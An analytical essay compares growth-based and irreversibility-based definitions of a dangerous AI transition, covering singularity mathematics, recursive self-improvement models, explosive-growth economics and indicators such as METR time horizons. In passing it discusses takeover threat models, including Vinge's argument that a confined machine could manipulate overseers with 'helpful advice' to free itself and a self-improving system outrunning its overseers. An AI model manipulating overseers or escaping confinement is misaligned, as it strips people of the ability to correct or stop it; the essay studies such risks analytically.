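# Runaway growth and irreversible loss of control as definitions of a dangerous AI transition

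## Two families of definitions for a dangerous AI transition

An AI transition is a period in which AI systems take over much of the work that people do now, changing the economy, scientific research and government. Economists, forecasters and AI companies have tried to say when such a transition would begin and how large it would be. Writers on the subject mainly define a dangerous transition either by speed, as change that accelerates without limit, or by control, as the moment when people can no longer correct the course of events.

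A *growth definition* dates the transition by how fast output, AI capability or research progress grows. An *irreversibility definition* dates it by when people can no longer correct its course. The choice affects what a government or a company would monitor. Growth shows up in economic statistics and test scores, at least after the fact, but no statistical office publishes a measure of whether people could still correct the transition's course if they tried.

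### Both answers in the word "singularity"

Both families of definitions come from the word "singularity". Mathematicians use it for a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. As x approaches zero, the size of 1/x grows without limit. This is called *divergence*, a term that writers on AI also use loosely for any growth whose rate keeps rising.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word "singularity" to technology in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue". Ulam gave this conversation one sentence in a long memoir, and he did not mention intelligent machines or control in it. Human affairs could lose their familiar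 form while people stayed fully in charge of them, as arguably happened when farming replaced hunting.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a mechanism for runaway growth. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is now usually called *recursive self-improvement*. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

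Good already treated growth and control separately. In that account, the explosion follows from the machine's skill at design, while whether people benefit depends on its docility. The paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so Good did not treat rapid growth as the danger.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, and that Good had understood the runaway but not pursued its worst consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

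Vinge argued that runaway growth and lost control are linked. He thought every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also thought confinement would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its overseers would have years of subjective time to devise "helpful advice" that happens to free it. These are serious arguments, but they rest on assumptions about rivalry and about the gap between a machine and its overseers that don't follow from a growth rate. If the overseers have comparably fast systems that they can trust, the machine's advantage shrinks. Vinge also thought people had some influence over the starting conditions, and he compared the singularity to an avalanche that small things set off, which implies that the time to act is before the runaway growth begins.

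A common present-day definition of the singularity, like Vinge's, combines accelerating technological growth with the loss of human control over it. People who use the word often mean only one of the two. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Someone could accept that description of growth and still believe that people can change course.

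### Defining the transition by growth

Most recent growth definitions derive from the term *transformative AI*, which Holden Karnofsky introduced at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

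Because "comparable" leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky gave a second, more detailed definition. AI would qualify if it could, unaided, do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives a transition of that size. It would also qualify if it could perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Finally, AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would qualify if it became the main driver of the transition.

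Karnofsky's definition does not mention a growth rate. It compares the size of the change with that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so a leap in surveillance might meet it without increasing output. He chose those revolutions partly because he believed they brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization", but he does not use permanence to test whether anyone has lost control.

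Open Philanthropy later published a clarification because most people who met the definition underestimated the size of the change he meant, taking it for something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business literature. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than that of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A footnote adds that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. If that is right, a transformation can be *locked in* (very hard to change for a very long time) decades before it shows up in the measures.

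Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra quantified the comparison. Her 2020 draft report forecast transformative AI from the amount of computation that training it might need. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of that report, gives her verbal standard as an impact on the world's trajectory at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. It notes that she also had a more precise version based on gross world product, the yearly output of all the world's economies. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes the precise version as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy". Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts the resulting growth rate at about 20 to 30 percent a year.

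An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years and is a third larger after a decade. At 30 percent a year, it doubles in under three years and is almost fourteen times its original size after a decade.

In Cotra's definition, the tenfold acceleration is what the software would cause if everyone who could profit from using it did so, a condition people tend to drop when they repeat the definition. Regulation or slow adoption could therefore hold actual growth near 3 percent even if transformative AI, in her sense, already existed.

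An economy that grows by a steady 30 percent a year is on an ordinary exponential path, which is not a singularity because output is finite at every date. *Super-exponential growth*, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising, is a stronger condition, and some models of it lead to a *finite-time singularity*, a date at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite. In their economics review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek distinguish automated production, which lets machines replicate themselves, from automated research, which lets machines improve themselves. They find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, so Cotra's kind of acceleration may not need recursive self-improvement.

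The growth thresholds are conventions, and nobody has shown that anything special happens at 10 percent or at 30. The Epoch AI summary suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same forecasting method under a somewhat different definition. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 overview from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites 10 percent growth in world GDP as one proposed marker of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The overview treats loss of control separately, among the risks, which is sensible because a growth threshold measures how large the change is but not whether people can manage it.

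### Defining the transition by the last chance to act

The irreversibility family of definitions starts from a suggestion by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's long-term future. He suggested that people concerned with a catastrophe should focus less on when it happens and more on "the time when you can do something about it". His example was climate change, where effects lag so far behind causes that the world might pass a point of no return long before the worst damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* quotes the remark and applies it to AI.

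Ord's own estimate of AI risk is also about control and does not take economic growth into account. In an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 percent. He gave people an 80 percent chance of surviving that transition "in charge of our future". That leaves a 20 percent chance that they don't, and 20 percent of 50 percent is his 10 percent risk.

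Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's essay on AI takeover gives irreversible loss of control its usual name in discussions of AI, the *point of no return*. This is the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and Kokotajlo considers it the date that matters. AI systems need not hold any political power on that day. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, and rivals will soon build and release their own versions. Conquest might take years after that, but the outcome is already settled. The essay allows that people may lose this influence over several years rather than in a day, and that the loss may already have begun.

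A weakness of his wording is that it ties the date to one group. AI safety researchers could lose all their influence while a legislature or an army still had plenty. A more general version avoids this by defining the point of no return as the last moment when action available to anyone could still restore an acceptable course.

A point of no return is related to *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or stop an AI system, but one can happen without the other. Authors disagree about whether a loss of control has to be permanent. If it can be temporary, a company might lose control of a system and regain it a few days later without anyone passing a point of no return. In Kokotajlo's confinement example, the point of no return comes before the loss of control, while the system is still confined.

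### Irreversible change that people can still steer

A third kind of definition also refers to irreversible change but does not belong to the irreversibility family. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found earlier definitions of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's, too vague. They studied the history of technology to see what transformations have in common, and concluded that it was "practically irreversible change" in the trajectories of human life and progress.

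Under this definition, a change is irreversible if its effects last a long time, undoing it would be impossible or extremely expensive, and it makes, damages or removes something that has no working substitute. Since nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory, the definition also includes a practical test. A change counts as irreversible in practice if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available after it has occurred.

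Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone then sort transformations by breadth and extremity. *Narrowly transformative AI* would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. *Transformative AI* would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. *Radically transformative AI* would match the agricultural or industrial revolution, so Karnofsky's original standard corresponds only to their top level. They use growth as supporting evidence. A general rise in productivity is one indicator of the middle level, and radical shifts in measures of human progress help to identify the top one. They leave the speed of the change to further research.

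Electrification easily passes their test. Trying to eliminate electricity now would disrupt health care and trade and very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. Yet societies routinely made decisions about electricity long after they could no longer give it up. They decided who owned the grid, how to generate power, what it should cost and which safety rules applied, and they revised those decisions when they disliked the results.

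Reversing a change means returning to the earlier state, while correcting it means reaching some acceptable state, which may be very different from the earlier one. The *recoverable set* consists of all situations from which people could still reach an acceptable state in time. A society that passes a point of no return leaves this set. If its earlier state was acceptable, it can no longer return to that state, so losing the ability to correct implies irreversible change. Irreversible change does not imply losing the ability to correct, however. Societies that adopted electricity left gaslight behind but stayed in the recoverable set.

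For the same reason, "irreversible" does not mean "bad". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "lock-in" without judging the path taken, and one of their examples is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still standard. They also suggest that AI surveillance could permanently change what states can do to their citizens, and they accept that the effects would reach much further if it produced a robust authoritarianism. In that case, the people most likely to correct the change would have lost the ability to do so, so electrification would be a poor guide.

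### Speed and recoverability vary separately

Electrification spread over decades and left societies able to adjust. European overseas conquest was also slow, but it did lasting harm. Kokotajlo observes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to follow the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850, and by then the conquered peoples had little prospect of changing the outcome. Kokotajlo warns against leaning heavily on the analogy. The word "unrecoverable" also needs some care, because many colonies did become independent centuries later, though this did not help the generations in between or restore the societies that conquest had destroyed.

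The fast cases have to be hypothetical, because the world economy has never grown by 30 percent a year. Good's proviso about docility is enough to construct them. The same intelligence explosion could come from a machine that helps people keep it under control or from one that does not, and the growth figures might look identical for a while. Vinge would have said the docile version was not at all likely. Fast growth may well make a loss of control more probable, since it leaves less time to notice and repair a mistake. But fast growth and loss of control are different properties, so a causal link between them needs evidence and cannot be settled by definition.

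| | People can still correct the course | People can no longer correct the course |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast change** | AI raises world growth to 30 percent a year, and people can still stop, retrain or replace the systems | A self-improving AI system outruns its overseers within weeks, and nobody can stop it |
| **Slow change** | Electrification: no way back to life without it, but societies still choose its fuels, owners and rules | European overseas conquest up to 1700, from the standpoint of the peoples who lost their independence |

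## The mathematics of runaway growth

Most models of runaway growth begin with one equation:

dx/dt = k x^p

Here x is whatever is growing, such as world output or the efficiency of AI software, and dx/dt is the amount it gains per year at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how strongly the current size of x affects its growth.

If x grows according to dx/dt = k x^p, with k positive, its percentage growth rate is k x^(p−1). When p is below 1, this rate falls as x gets larger. With p = 0, for example, x gains the same amount every year, and with p = 1/2 it eventually grows like the square of time. When p equals 1, the rate stays at k. This is ordinary exponential growth, x = x₀ e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. When p is above 1, the rate rises as x gets larger.

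For any p other than 1, the solution is

x^(1−p) = x₀^(1−p) + (1−p) k t

If p is above 1, the last term is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks steadily until it reaches zero. The left-hand side is then 1 divided by x^(p−1), which can be zero only if x is infinite. That happens at the date

t* = x₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

With p = 2, a starting value of 1 and k = 0.5 a year, the formula gives a t* of two years. The quantity is 2 after one year, 10 after 1.8 years and 100 after 1.98 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the two years. An exponential with the same start and the same k reaches only 2.7 after two years.

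| Exponent p | x after 1 year | x after 1.8 years | x after 2 years | Date of singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | none |
| 1/2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | none |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | none |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 20 years |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | infinite | 2 years |

The row for p = 1.1 matters most for AI because the estimates of p below cluster around 1. After two years, that curve is less than 6 percent ahead of the exponential, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. But the p = 1.1 curve becomes infinite at year 20, while the exponential always stays finite.

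### How AI research could push the exponent above 1

Economists who apply this equation to AI usually start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out like this:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of technology or ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time may duplicate each other's work, so twice as many may get less than twice as much done. The positive number β reflects how ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If L is fixed, A feeds back into its own growth with an exponent of 1−β, which is below 1, so technology can't sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's account, a growing population sustained that growth.

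AI changes this because software can do the research. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets from a given amount of computation, and let C be the computing power available for research. The amount of AI labour is then C times A. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the original growth equation with p = 1+λ−β. The exponent is above 1, and growth runs away, when λ is larger than β. This means that the extra labour from each efficiency gain, after allowing for duplicated work, more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next gain.

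Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* states the condition in a form that researchers can try to measure. If output (here, efficiency) doubles exactly once each time cumulative research input doubles, growth is exponential. If it doubles more than once, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the model above, the number of output doublings per doubling of input is λ/β, which much of the literature calls r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the exponent p is 1.1. Ord uses r for the exponent instead, but both numbers pass 1 at the same point.

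Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but the evidence for any particular exponent is thin. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of the exponent for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the range also includes values below 1, and the article finds serious problems in the underlying data on research inputs and outputs. Exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to opposite long-run outcomes, so these estimates don't settle which outcome to expect.

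*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model from one kind of research to a network of sectors, in which progress in one raises research productivity in others. It adds a second feedback loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns, so no sector has to pass the threshold alone. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

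Such a result depends on holding λ constant, as standard models do, so that doubling the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion whether it starts from a thousand researchers or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

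These models also differ from Good's intelligence explosion. Because A measures efficiency, they describe explosive growth in the amount of AI labour at a given level of skill. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Growth that accelerates forever and stays finite

In the equation dx/dt = k x^p, every super-exponential path ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of x. He replaces the power with a general function, giving dA/dt = f(A), where A is any measure of AI capability and f(A) is always positive. Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, eventually exceeds every fixed level, but this does not guarantee a singularity.

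To find the extra requirement, consider how long A takes to climb a small step dA. At speed f(A), the climb takes dA/f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting value A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Ord's *blow-up condition* is that this total is finite. For f(A) = 0.5 A² and a start of 1, the integral is two years, as in the example above. For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, even though the percentage growth rate rises without limit. The solution is a double exponential, A = A₀^(e^t). Starting from about 2.7, A reaches 15 after one unit of time, roughly 1,600 after two, and half a billion after three. A keeps accelerating but is finite at every date.

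An equation of this form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another's work. But a little duplicated work could easily disturb the balance, and Ord accepts that in continuous models the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow.

He still draws a practical warning from it. If some measure of capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after and so on, it would never become infinite, though many people would take the first three months for the approach to a singularity. Whether the integral converges depends on the whole future path, so no finite run of measurements can settle it without strong assumptions about the form of f.

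### Why the length of each round matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain in capability immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. Including it in the equations makes a singularity much harder to reach.

Suppose every round takes six months. By any given date, AI systems have completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the gains. Even with f(A) = A², which gives a singularity in the continuous model, growth in fixed steps is only doubly exponential. The total also stays finite if rounds get shorter, as long as they never fall below some fixed minimum, such as one second.

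A singularity becomes possible again if generation times shrink towards zero. Write Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the capability that it adds. Ord's theorem is that A has a singularity if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The sum of all the Tₙ is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord names this the *Zeno condition*.
- The sum of all the ΔAₙ grows past every limit, so that the gains don't level off. He names this the *boundlessness condition*.

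This follows because, if the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If boundlessness fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. When both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before the date by which infinitely many rounds have finished.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years. Suppose AI researchers running on those computers took over improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

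Real chip development has also needed more labour and capital over time, and a factory can't produce a new generation of chips in an arbitrarily short time. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings then take just under four years and multiply speed by 32. After that, speed doubles every month. This growth is exponential and has no singularity, but it still multiplies speed by 4,096 each year, which people would struggle to follow.

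A singularity requires both that A grow without limit and that the rounds take a finite total time, and neither condition can make up for a shortfall in the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. This produces no singularity, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. In his other example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A, which does produce a singularity, but only after about 100 units. If both processes start with A at 1, then after four rounds, or slightly over two units of time, A is a 620-digit number in the first and about 3 in the second. For someone concerned about the next few years, the process without a singularity is therefore far more worrying.

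*Doubling time* is how long capability takes to double, whereas generation time is how long one round of improvement takes. A round that lasts one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that lasts two seconds and quadruples it. If gains per round keep growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every round still takes six months. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 review of recursive self-improvement, notes that larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next, and that the cost of checking each new system may rise.

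Ord thinks that rounds of improvement range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, through months for better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The loops that take seconds cover only a small part of what improves AI, so they would probably run out of gains quickly if nothing else changed. Each of the longer loops probably has a minimum duration too.

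He therefore finds it plausible that growth will go through several phases. It starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, becomes super-exponential while AI shortens the rounds, and settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Eventually capability levels off, perhaps at a limit of the hardware or training data, which could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not rule one out.

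### Infinite on one scale, 100 percent on another

A quantity can also become infinite because of how somebody chose to measure it, which is another reason not to read too much into a singularity in a graph. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was an artefact of the coordinates and that nothing becomes infinite there.

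Ord's example for AI is the *mean time between failures*, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system fails on 10 percent of its tasks, and its failure rate falls linearly to zero over two years. Its accuracy rises from 90 percent to 95 percent after one year, 99 percent after 1.8 years and 100 percent after two. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 to 100, and then to infinity. This is the curve from the worked example with p = 2, multiplied by ten. The mean time between failures has a singularity at year two, even though accuracy has risen steadily by only ten percentage points.

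Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, and a system could reach it without being creative or quick to learn. Efficiency may be similar, since even with unlimited computation, current training methods might not produce skill in work that nobody has a clear way to score.

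Some changes of scale, such as taking a logarithm, don't affect whether or when a quantity becomes infinite, but they can change whether its growth is exponential or super-exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. A claim that AI capability is "accelerating" therefore needs a reason for preferring the scale on which it accelerates.

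### The case for explosive growth in the economy

World output is a less arbitrary measure than most capability scores, and many growth definitions use it. The historical case for explosive growth is that the economy has already followed something like the equation above. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over very long periods, because more people produced more ideas, which improved technology and allowed the world to feed more people. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a version of the growth equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In his median projection, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, and the earliest output figures are rough reconstructions.

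Growth per person in the United States has held at about 2 percent a year for more than a century, which is an obvious difficulty for the idea of runaway growth. Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and Epoch AI, debated what this steadiness implies for AI in *The Great Inflection?* (*Asterisk*, 2023). They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Assuming AI that can perform most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at about 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

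Besiroglu attributed the century of steady growth to the limits of human reproduction. Rising output stopped speeding up population growth, because a population can't grow much faster than a few percent a year however rich people become. The number of AI workers can grow faster, since a company can add more by buying chips. On this view, electricity and computers failed to accelerate growth because neither could replace human labour in all kinds of work.

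In the simplest model behind Trammell and Korinek's finding on automated production, machines can do all work, including building more machines, so output grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve. If the machines also improve, growth is super-exponential. A fixed supply of land or other natural resources can prevent super-exponential growth without making growth slow. If land receives 5 percent of income, full automation raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold, from about 2 percent to about 26 percent a year in an economy whose technology improves by 1.3 percent a year. That growth would meet the Asterisk definition even though it is only exponential.

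The result assumes that producers can partly work around a shortage of land. If some resource is essential and nothing can replace it, growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is near and point out that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

### The case from bottlenecks

Clancy's main objection is that the tasks left to people would limit the speed of progress. He drew on a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which invention requires many different tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly, people still have to do the other half. The displaced workers can move to those tasks and finish them in half the time, so progress doubles in speed but doesn't explode. If people automate 1 percent of tasks a year while each remaining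 task gets 1 percent harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays steady, as it did in the twentieth century.

Economists call such tasks *weak links*, because total output depends on the scarcest of them. Suppose an economy has four equally important tasks that are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Output is then 1 divided by the sum of 1/Y for each task, where Y is how much of that task gets done. If machines take over three of the tasks and perform them without limit, and all the workers move to the fourth, output rises 16-fold and then stops growing.

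A 16-fold rise over ten years would still amount to about 32 percent growth a year, well above the threshold in the debate, but over a century it would be less than 3 percent a year. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the rise would happen. Besiroglu conceded that explosive growth probably needs accelerating or complete automation, and he expected such automation because the computation used to train AI systems had been doubling every six months. He argued that even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks, output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude, and that investors would direct money to whatever was limiting output.

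Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the process down. Crops take time to grow, and medical trials have to wait for diseases to progress. Many jobs leave no data that a machine could learn from, and regulators require licences and permits. Some people will also prefer a human performer or judge. He thought that no single obstacle would be enough, but that they would add up. Besiroglu replied that AI could run many experiments in parallel and replace others with simulations. Clancy called such replies speculative. That is fair, but his own list also depends on guesses about how well a far more capable system would get around each obstacle.

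In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to quantify the weak links. They estimate that since 1950 the main gain from automation has come from moving tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private business sector would have had 87 percent less productivity growth up to 2023. They then simulate two futures in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, though not until around 2060.

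These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks became automated in each year by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". The gap between the two simulations is more informative than either date. It comes from the assumed speed of automation, which Clancy and Besiroglu were arguing about. Growth accelerates in both simulations, but income becomes infinite only when machines take over the last weak links. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if task automation advances fast enough.

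Bottlenecks can slow the growth of output without limiting harm, so a definition of a dangerous transition based on output growth would miss damage done before growth speeds up. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a chain with weak links is also easy to break, so someone who misuses a powerful AI system to attack one essential part of the economy could cause great harm long before AI has made the whole economy grow faster.

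### Growth definitions without infinity

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects a real quantity to become infinite, except in special cases like the time between failures. Ord treats t* as a date by which the model must have broken down and factors outside it must be determining the path. Until then, the equation may still describe much of the path better than an exponential would, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic that will eventually run out of people to infect.

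A growth definition therefore does not need a singularity if it names a quantity and a finite threshold. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, uses a formulation of this kind, in which a singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The Asterisk definition is stricter about numbers, and it excludes brief spurts and recoveries from slumps by requiring a full decade.

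An AI transition may be dangerous even without acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability, and a test for super-exponential growth might never detect a problem.

The shape of the curve affects how precisely a growth definition can date a transition. In the worked example with p = 2, x passes 100 about a week before it passes 1,000, so people who disagree about which threshold to use would still agree on the date to within about a week. On the matching exponential path, x passes the same two thresholds 4.6 years apart. If generation times have a floor, as Ord expects, growth ends up closer to exponential, and the date of the transition depends heavily on the chosen threshold.

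## How acceleration is measured

Anyone who applies a growth definition has to choose which measurements to watch. Economic statistics react slowest, because companies have to adopt AI and reorganise their work before output changes. Capability tests can show a change as soon as testers get access to a new model. Measures of research productivity can show a change earlier, while AI is still helping to build that model. *Pretraining loss*, a score of how badly a language model predicts unseen text, is quicker still for the developer, who can compute it before the later stages of training. The quicker measures give more warning but are less informative about the effects on people's lives.

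### Economic output

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity". He meant a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy at an ever-increasing pace and growth rises rapidly. He proposed six signs of it:

- Capital, such as machines and software, can easily replace labour.
- Productivity growth rises.
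- A growing share of income goes to the owners of capital.
- The stock of capital grows relative to output, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
- Computers, software and other information capital make up a growing share of all capital.
- Official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth.

Most of these signs concern capital because machines can multiply much faster than human workers. Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that the singularity was not near.

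Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows these questions using monthly US data. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. It leaves out substitutability and unrecorded productivity growth because both are hard to measure regularly. It also leaves out the capital-to-output ratio, which could move either way. The ratio might rise if companies add machines before automation raises output much, then fall if each machine later produces more.

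The lab's other indicators include interest rates, energy use and the share of a good's price that pays for capital at every stage of its supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent, machines would be making both the good and the machines that make it, without human labour. This self-replication drives growth in Trammell and Korinek's model of automated production.

For each indicator, the lab estimates a trend and the usual size of fluctuations from data that typically run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates how the indicator might have moved since 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level. An indicator counts as mild evidence of takeoff if its average over the past year reaches the top fifth of the simulations, and as strong evidence if it reaches the top twentieth.

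| Rating in June 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild evidence | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity and in total factor productivity (output growth that added labour and capital don't explain); real interest rates; capital's share along supply chains (two versions); growth in energy consumption |

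If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the twelve indicators would earn a mild or strong rating by chance. Five earned one, which is suggestive, but several overlap, so they don't count as five separate pieces of evidence. Both indicators rated strong have been rising since long before the current wave of AI, and the test deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present", and Trammell, who works on the tracker, finds little sign of rapid automation in the macroeconomic data.

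Economic growth is far below the usual thresholds. World output has been growing by about 3 percent a year, whereas Cotra's tenfold acceleration implies 20 to 30 percent. In the United States, output growth is around its historical average, and productivity growth has stayed near recent levels.

Economic output is also a slow way to confirm a transition. The definition that Clancy and Besiroglu used in their *Asterisk* debate requires explosive growth to last for a decade, so economists could confirm it only ten years after it began. Interest rates might move sooner. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. The lab finds that real interest rates are elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. Either investors as a group don't expect explosive growth soon, or they expect it but aren't yet acting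 on it.

### Capability tests

Two capability measures appear in most arguments about acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. In early 2026, it revised its set of tasks, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones. The newer models' horizon then appeared to double every three to four months, depending on which release years the calculation included, which means it grew by a factor of 8 to 16 per year. This faster growth is still exponential unless the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

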